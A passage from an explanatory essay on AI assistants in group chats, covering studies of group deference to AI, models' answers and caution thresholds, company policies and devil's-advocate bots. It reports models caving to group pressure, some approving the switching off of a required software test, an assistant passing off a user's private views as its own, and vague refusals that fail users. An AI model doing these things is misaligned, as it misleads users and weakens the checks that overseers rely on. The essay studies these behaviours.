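The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. The groups followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and it was right in only about 57% of cases. They gained about 0.57 × 13 ≈ 7 percentage points from following more good advice and lost about 0.43 × 15 ≈ 6 points from following more bad advice. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same behaviour would have made the groups more accurate by about 10 points.

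The chat logs give some indication of why groups deferred to the AI. Its prediction appeared as the first message in the chatroom, and some groups opened the discussion by stating whether they agreed with it. Others used it to settle disagreements, as in "let's just go with the machine". The groups had to reach a consensus before moving on, which made the AI's prediction a convenient compromise. Relatives in a chat can keep disagreeing, although the cousin did tag Meta AI to settle an argument.

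Groups whose members had different approaches to the task followed the AI less, but they weren't more accurate. The comparison between groups and people working alone wasn't fully randomized, because 22 of the 93 people who worked alone had been assigned to groups that failed to form. COMPAS gave only a prediction, whereas a chatbot can explain its answer and respond to objections.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, a study of 46 students. The students solved 19 logic puzzles, alone or in groups of four, with help from what looked like a chatbot. The researchers had written its answers in advance and made six of them wrong. Groups abandoned correct answers for the chatbot's wrong ones less often than individuals did. Their final accuracy was 75% to 79%, compared with 69% for people working alone with the chatbot.

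With only about six groups, chance could explain much of this, but the type of question probably matters too. A student who has solved a puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but nobody in Chiang's chatrooms could show that a defendant would reoffend. The question of whether garlic water can replace tablets falls in between, because the evidence exists but most relatives can't evaluate it.

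### Expert teams and two AIs

Expert groups seldom abandon a correct answer because of an AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers and explanations from two AI teammates and gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were correct 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were correct 81.7% of the time. A randomly chosen AI teammate was correct 59.4% of the time.

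Teams whose first answer was correct switched to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. That rate rose to over 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. The AIs' confidence scores helped little, because when the humans and an AI disagreed, choosing the more confident side worked about as well as guessing. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question made teams more willing to give up wrong answers.

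AI support for a team's own mistake was more harmful. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available correct answer 64.5% of the time. In the family's case, a reply that wrongly supports the aunt could make her and her allies much harder to persuade, even if the nephew then posts a correct answer from another chatbot.

Gor and colleagues didn't compare teams with people working alone, so their results can't show whether being in a team helped. The players also improved with practice, cutting their error rate on these questions from 28% to 18% over the tournament. They could see how each AI performed from question to question, whereas a family may never find out whether Meta AI was right.

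### An AI that runs the discussion

The pharmacy cousin can correct a mistake only if she mentions what she knows, and an AI can encourage her to do so. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues tested this in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) with 138 groups of three strangers. Each group had to choose the best of three job candidates. Every member had some facts the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them.

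Groups of three people each had to choose the best candidate. In a third of the groups, an AI sent messages to everyone. In another third, it messaged each member privately, and the rest had no AI. The AI did not know which candidate was best. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives when people agreed too quickly. All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without the AI and 56.5% (26 out of 46) of groups with it, whether its messages were shared or private.

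The two settings had identical scores, but one could still work better than the other, because with 46 groups in each, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points either way. Shared messages led people to reveal more of the facts that only they knew about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 without the AI. With private messages the average was 1.9, which was not significantly higher than without the AI. Some of the improvement may also have come from groups agreeing more often, because the AI made unanimous votes more common and a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous.

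This AI offered no answer of its own for the group to copy. When an AI does contribute information, its timing can matter. *It Depends on the Timing* (2023) found that teams made better decisions when a chatbot shared critical information in the first half of a discussion than in the second. That information was useful, and wrong information might do more harm if shared early. In Natali and colleagues' study, groups that discussed a puzzle before seeing the chatbot's answer were misled less often, but they also rejected more of its correct answers.

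### What a warning does to persuasion

A sceptical relative might attack the AI itself instead of its answer. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested something similar with 2,144 Americans. Each participant believed a claim that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, then tried to change their mind over three rounds of conversation.

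Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken claim fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning therefore cut persuasion by

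(1.20 − 0.86)/1.20 ≈ 28%,

with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, somewhat like the pairs in Johnson and colleagues' study who challenged a voice agent together. But ChatGPT was defending the view of most experts, so the warning mainly helped people hold on to their mistakes. Doubt about an AI's motives can make people as resistant to its correct answers as to its wrong ones.

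The experiment only approximates a sceptic in a group. Researchers gave the warning before a private conversation, and it concerned party politics. A relative who writes "you can't trust that thing" after Meta AI has replied might have less effect because people have already read the answer, or more effect because they know her. Asch's finding that one dissenter greatly weakens a majority suggests that she could also encourage others to object.

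### When the model gives in to the group

A group can also change the AI's answer. In *Who Has the Final Say?* (2025), Arlinghaus, Kenneweg and colleagues asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to choose between two candidates for a job as a long-haul pilot. They then told it that others preferred the opposite candidate and asked for a final choice. GPT-4o switched in 40.2% of runs when a single partner disagreed, and in 1,134 of 1,135 runs when all eight members of a group did. It even gave up a candidate it had chosen at least 99% of the time when nobody objected.

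A model that yields this easily gives the group its own opinion back with added authority. Suppose Meta AI alone would be right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and the family has already told it what most of them believe. If it answers independently, it agrees with a correct majority 90% of the time and with a wrong one 10% of the time, so its agreement multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 9. If it gives in 40% of the time when it would have disagreed, the multiplier is

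(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4)/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.94/0.46 ≈ 2.

If the model always gives in to the group, the multiplier is 1, and the family learns nothing from its agreement. When a model that sometimes gives in disagrees, that is still strong evidence, because it did not give in to the group.

Some newer models resist much better. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) placed AI models in simulated teams where a teammate asked them to approve switching off a required software test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more backed the request. It approved in only 8% with fifteen neutral teammates, so the increase came from support for the request, not the size of the team. Claude Fable 5.1's approval rate rose from 0% with one teammate to 11% with sixteen. OpenAI's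 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon never approved.

These models were deciding whether to break a rule, so the results may not carry over to a factual question about garlic water. The teammates were also simulated, and a model might respond differently to a real aunt who is upset. Telling a model to stick to the evidence may not stop it from repeating a mistake. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), GPT-4o mini and two other models still adopted wrong answers from earlier messages when given such an instruction. Labelling those messages as coming from a teammate or a tool made no detectable difference.

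Arlinghaus and colleagues recommend asking for the AI's judgement before showing it anyone else's opinion. This is easier with Meta AI than with ChatGPT in a Slack channel. Meta AI receives only what people send it, so someone can ask it a neutral question without mentioning the argument. ChatGPT can read the channel's discussion, and it may already have read nine people agreeing by the time a colleague asks for its view.

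## How cautious should a model be when several people are listening?

A large audience does not by itself justify more caution. If Meta AI gives the family a wrong answer about garlic water, it can mislead twelve people instead of one, but a right answer can also help twelve. How cautious the model should be depends on whether the group setting changes the balance between harm and benefit, and whether staying quiet could also do harm.

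### A rule for when to answer

Let p be the chance that the model is right, B the benefit of a right answer to one reader, and H the harm of a wrong one. If saying nothing has no effect, the model should answer when

pB > (1 − p)H,

which is the same as

p > H/(B + H).

With B = 1 and H = 4, the threshold is 4/5, so the model should answer if it is more than 80% likely to be right. With twelve readers, the total benefit and the total harm are both twelve times as large, so the threshold is still 80%.

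Having a group of listeners changes the threshold only if it changes harm (H) and benefit (B) by different proportions. Doubling H alone raises the threshold to 8/9, or 0.89, while doubling B alone lowers it to 4/6, or 0.67.

Onward spread could raise the threshold. Liu and colleagues estimated that harmful WhatsApp messages reached nearly twice as many people as other viral ones. If wrong AI answers spread that much further than right ones, the threshold would be about 0.89, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

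Objections push it down. Suppose that someone in the family objects to 22% of wrong answers and 8% of right ones, and that an objection completely cancels an answer's effect. The threshold is then

(4 × 0.78)/(0.92 + 4 × 0.78) ≈ 0.77.

A group can also change p. Suppose Meta AI's answer is right for the cousin 95% of the time but right for each of the other eleven relatives only 75% of the time, because their ages, illnesses and medicines differ. The average is

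(0.95 + 11 × 0.75)/12 ≈ 0.77,

which is below 0.80. The model should then give this answer to the cousin privately but not to the group, even though the threshold hasn't moved. It could also answer a narrower question that has the same answer for everyone. "Don't swap prescribed tablets for garlic water without asking your doctor" is as good advice for the aunt as for the nephew.

### When harm grows faster than benefit

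Some mistakes are much worse when everyone makes them at once. If one hiker wrongly thinks a river is shallow enough to cross, her five companions can pull her out, but if an AI has told all six that it is shallow, there may be nobody left on the bank to help. The same problem arises when a group does something it can't undo, such as paying a deposit to a fraudulent landlord. People who ask the same model separately may get the same wrong answer, but they are less likely to act on it together.

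An accusation can also do more harm in a group. Suppose someone asks an assistant in a Slack channel who caused yesterday's outage, and it names the wrong engineer. In a private chat, only one person would wrongly suspect her, but in the channel she could lose the trust of everyone she works with, although only one or two of them needed the name to fix the problem. She would also have to defend herself in front of her colleagues, or, if she isn't there, she may not know she was accused.

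Private facts need a change to the rule, because a right answer can do the damage. If the cousin pastes in a list of the aunt's tablets, Meta AI might correctly explain that one of them is usually for a condition she has kept from her family. Call the harm of a right answer L. The threshold becomes

p > H/(B − L + H).

With L = 0.5, it rises from 0.80 to 0.89. Once L is as large as B, no level of accuracy is high enough.

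A group that includes a child is difficult because one reply has to suit everybody. Suppose a frank answer is worth 1 unit to each of eleven adults. If we add up the benefits and harms, the model should withhold the answer if it would harm the child by more than 11 units. The adults would lose something, but they could still ask in private.

Taking sides in an ongoing dispute carries different risks. The loser may feel humiliated even if the verdict is right, and a wrong verdict strengthens the position of whoever was mistaken, as it did in Gor and colleagues' trivia teams. OpenAI still suggested using ChatGPT in group chats as "an impartial referee" for friendly debates. That seems fine for an argument about pizza toppings, but less suitable for the aunt's argument, which is about whether she takes her medicine.

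### The case for holding back in company

One argument for extra caution is that the benefit of a right answer levels off as a group grows, while the harm of a wrong one does not. A larger group is more likely to include someone who already knows the answer. In the family, the nephew does, so a correct reply partly repeats what he has said, while a wrong one could lead the others to ignore him. In Chiang and colleagues' study, groups followed an algorithm's wrong predictions more often than individuals did. Once a few relatives have endorsed a wrong reply, the aunt can't reject it without also disagreeing with people she will see again. Garimella and colleagues found few corrections, which suggests that other members seldom repair the damage.

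When an AI answers a group, most of the audience never chose to consult it. Someone who opens a chatbot probably has some idea of how far to trust it, but a grandmother who sees an AI's answer in the family chat may have opened the chat to look at baby photos.

Mistakes are also harder to correct in a group than in a private chat, where the assistant has misled only one person and can correct itself to them directly. In a family group chat, some relatives will read the first reply and miss the correction, and one may already have sent a screenshot to people outside the chat. The model therefore has good reason to be surer before it answers a group.

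### The case against

The opposing argument starts by rejecting the assumption that silence has no effect. If saying nothing costs each reader C, the model should answer when

p > (H − C)/(B + H).

With C = 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70. For the aunt, C could be much larger, because she may stop taking her tablets when the assistant answers cautiously. A vague answer, like a wrong one, fails twelve people at once. It may also mislead them, as ChatGPT's unsure verdicts may have done in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment.

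A group can also take a refusal as support for one side. If Meta AI replies to the argument with "I can't give medical advice", all twelve relatives see it decline to contradict the aunt, and she can point out that even the AI won't say she is wrong. In a private chat, the same refusal might only have led the cousin to look elsewhere.

On this view, private chats need extra caution more than group chats do, because they have no witnesses. Participants in Johnson and colleagues' study argued with a voice agent when they shared it, but rarely noticed it steering them when they used it alone. If a model were cautious only in groups, that would push people towards private chats, and they would return to the group with their own versions of what the AI had told them. Companies can also find public mistakes more easily. The update that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies was live for 16 hours,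 and a similar fault in private conversations might have lasted longer.

The case against extra caution seems stronger for ordinary factual questions, because corrections are rare in groups and current models are usually right about well-established facts. It is weaker for accusations and private facts, because few readers need the information and the person harmed gains nothing from the answer. Much of this judgement relies on studies of people. If relatives' endorsements turned out to make wrong AI answers far more persuasive than right ones, models would need to be more cautious with ordinary questions in groups too.

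### What the companies' documents say

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, warns about sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person that "may get amplified through social media" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's remedies include avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving people what they need to make their own decisions. So OpenAI treats onward spread as a reason for care, at least for claims about individuals. It also commits to giving ChatGPT users easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information", which supports telling the aunt plainly about her tablets.

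OpenAI's rules for conflicting instructions are easier to apply to one user than to twelve. OpenAI's instructions outrank a developer's, which outrank a user's. When two instructions have the same rank, the later one replaces the earlier one. This works well when one person changes her mind. But if the nephew asks ChatGPT to cite medical sources and the aunt then tells it not to, a model that followed the rule literally would obey the aunt because her message came later.

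OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The guidance on premises could help in a group chat, where a question often contains one side's version of an argument. OpenAI has also tried to make private answers less hesitant. In the same notes, it said in March 2026 that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats and dead ends.

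OpenAI had more specific rules for ChatGPT's group chats, which it is now retiring. The rules covered when ChatGPT should speak, what it should remember and what it should do when a minor was present. Users could give ChatGPT custom instructions for each group, such as a particular tone. ChatGPT could also react to messages with emojis, but a thumbs-up from an AI expresses approval without giving reasons that people can check. When OpenAI announced the product, it did not describe a higher standard of accuracy for answers to groups. In its retirement notice, OpenAI says it will apply what it learned to other products but doesn't say what it learned.

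Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is the final authority on the character and behaviour the company wants from its model, Claude. Anthropic summarises it as covering how Claude should help its "principals": Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Claude should also consider the interests of third parties. If a cousin used Claude in a family chat, whether an aunt in the chat could also give it instructions would depend on the product. She could if the product treated everyone in the chat as a user. If it treated only the cousin as the user, Claude would have to consider the aunt's interests but would not have to follow her instructions.

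Anthropic also wants Claude to speak frankly and treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. This is a reason to avoid vague answers in any setting. This principle is easier to apply to the cousin, who asked the question, than to the relatives who didn't.

WhatsApp protects the family's privacy with rules about who can call Meta AI and what it receives, but those rules don't cover how sure the assistant should be before it contradicts someone in front of eleven relatives. Grok's July 2025 failure suggests that xAI's instructions also have to account for strangers who want to provoke it.

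### Ways to be careful and still answer

One way to limit a model's influence without silencing it is to have it speak only when someone calls it. Gruber (2025), who advised the group-messaging app Wavelength, recalled that its AI bots worked this way. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to decide when to join in, which Gruber called "a really hard problem to solve". His evidence is experience with a product rather than an experiment.

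An assistant that joins a conversation only when called won't intrude when nobody wants it. But whoever calls it chooses when to ask and how to word the question, and the assistant can't warn the family about a dangerous claim that nobody asks about. Waiting for a call may also restrict the assistant less than it seems to, since most pairs in Johnson and colleagues' study invited their voice agent in early and then let it stay.

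Another option is for the model to state its uncertainty and its sources, though the evidence for this is mixed. Specific explanations helped trivia teams more than confidence scores did in Gor and colleagues' study, but naming an authority added little to corrections in Badrinathan and Chauchard's. Still, a source gives the one relative willing to check a place to start.

Where a warning appears probably matters too, because a screenshot or summary may leave out a caveat in the last sentence. Saying which part of an answer is uncertain also helps. Meta AI could say firmly that garlic water does not replace prescribed tablets, and add that the safety of garlic supplements depends on a person's other medicines. A general warning that AI can make mistakes casts the same doubt on both statements.

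The model could also give the group a short general answer and offer personal details in private. This would help when private facts are involved or when relatives have different needs. It could also reduce embarrassment, which Do and colleagues observed when a bot singled people out publicly, and which probably kept villagers in Banerjee and colleagues' study from asking questions. However, nobody else could check what the model tells each person. If the model discovers a mistake in the shared answer while replying privately, it would need to correct the shared answer too, without disclosing who asked.

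People could also write down their own view before they see the AI's. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who wrote down their own answers first copied a wrong majority far less often. But writing down a view may also make people less likely to take good advice, as discussing a puzzle first did in Natali and colleagues' study. If it halves the effect of both right and wrong answers, B and H both fall by half and the threshold stays the same.

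This option makes more sense for a team averaging independent budget estimates than for the aunt, who has already committed to a position in front of her family. Private notes would let people commit without taking a public stand, and the AI should ideally answer before it sees the notes.

### An AI that argues against the majority

A devil's advocate deliberately argues against the prevailing view. The role is awkward for a person because others may not take an assigned objection seriously and may hold it against whoever makes it. An AI can take the role without having to protect its standing in the group.

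*Voice for the Voiceless*, an anonymised manuscript, describes an experiment with 96 Korean adults in groups of four. In each group, three people played senior employees and one played a junior. The groups discussed whom to promote and which company to hire. Their instructions led the seniors to favour safe choices and the junior to favour ambitious ones. The seniors could recommend a bonus for the junior, who knew this and so had a reason not to annoy them.

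Every group did one task without an AI. For the other task, some groups had an assistant built on GPT-4o that posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. The remaining groups had the same assistant, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and presented as its own opinion. The seniors didn't know about this.

The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Psychological safety means how safe people felt about speaking up.

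| | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relayed the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

Juniors who had the private channel, which was meant to protect them, felt less safe and more marginalised than juniors in either of the other conditions. The interviews suggest why. Some seniors dismissed the assistant, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it". A junior who had hoped for more recognition was "a little intimidated" when the group ignored her view when the AI expressed it. Others thought the AI argued their case too weakly.

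Counterarguments that the AI generated itself worked better. According to the manuscript, they made the atmosphere more flexible and raised satisfaction. They may also have made juniors feel less marginalised, but only about a dozen juniors had this version, and their ratings varied widely. The groups chose the seniors' preferred option 79% of the time in one task and 83% in the other, so the juniors had little influence on the outcome.

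*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar benefits from AI counterarguments among 48 people in 12 groups. Both seniors and juniors were more satisfied with the discussion and its result, and the extra mental effort was small and not statistically significant. The design, tasks and payments match those in *Voice for the Voiceless*, and 12 groups is half of that experiment's total, so the participants may well be the same people and the findings probably aren't independent confirmation. The tasks had no correct answer, so greater satisfaction doesn't show that the groups decided better.

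A private channel could also give a bad idea more authority than it deserves. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, which describes the design of such a system, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) warn that promoting minority opinions without checking them may introduce new biases. In the family chat, the aunt could privately send Meta AI her theory about garlic, and it would present the theory to her relatives as its own.

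### ArgumentBot and the effect of an AI label

*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two much larger trials, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, of an AI that adds missing arguments without taking a side. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes in a chatroom discussing whether health care should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, the AI, called ArgumentBot, compared the discussion with a list of arguments and picked one that nobody had mentioned. It posted the argument with the words "Have you considered" and didn't ask anyone to respond.

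The list of arguments came from a survey of 66 experts, and two of the researchers wrote a short explanation of each one in advance. The language model only had to work out which arguments were missing, so it had little opportunity to invent facts.

The bot, named Alex, appeared as either an ordinary participant or a moderator. In the second trial, some groups saw a label identifying Alex as an AI. The table shows the average number of different arguments in each group's discussion.

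| How the bot appeared | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Participant, labelled as AI | not tested | 16.4 |
| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Moderator, labelled as AI | not tested | 16.6 |

Groups that had the bot mentioned 5% to 13% more arguments than groups without it. That is one or two extra arguments, and the bot posted three, so people may mostly have picked up its suggestions rather than thought of new arguments.

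The moderator had the clearest effect on individuals. It raised the number of arguments each person mentioned by 0.33 standard deviations in the first trial and 0.23 in the second. The ordinary participant raised it by 0.16 in the first trial but had no detectable effect in the second. People may pay more attention to a moderator, but the chatroom also highlighted the moderator's messages in orange, which could explain some of the difference.

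Labelling the moderator as an AI made no statistically significant difference. The labelled moderator had an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, 0.08 less than the unlabelled one. Vuk and colleagues conclude that the label didn't matter much, but their published results imply a margin of error of roughly 0.12 either way on the 0.08 difference, so the label could have removed most of the moderator's effect or none of it. The trials do show that an openly labelled AI can broaden a discussion, so a company has little excuse for hiding the label.

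This seems to conflict with the case of the seniors who ignored an AI because it was an AI, but the two settings were quite different. The seniors had more power than the junior and wanted a particular outcome, and it's easier to ignore an argument when you have the votes to win without answering it. The people in the chatroom were equals who didn't have to decide anything.

ArgumentBot also had drawbacks. It didn't make participation more equal. In the second trial, people in all four bot conditions felt they had less opportunity to contribute, by 0.12 to 0.20 standard deviations, although the first trial found no such effect. Groups with a moderator bot also tended to rate the discussion as less representative of different views, even though they had heard more arguments. Three interruptions in ten minutes may have been too many.

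Adding missing arguments suits open questions, such as how an office should use AI. It is riskier when a question has a clear answer. If Meta AI gave the family the best case for garlic water for balance, the aunt might think doctors disagree about her tablets. The most important fact missing from that chat is whether anyone has already stopped taking their medicine, and Meta AI could ask about that.
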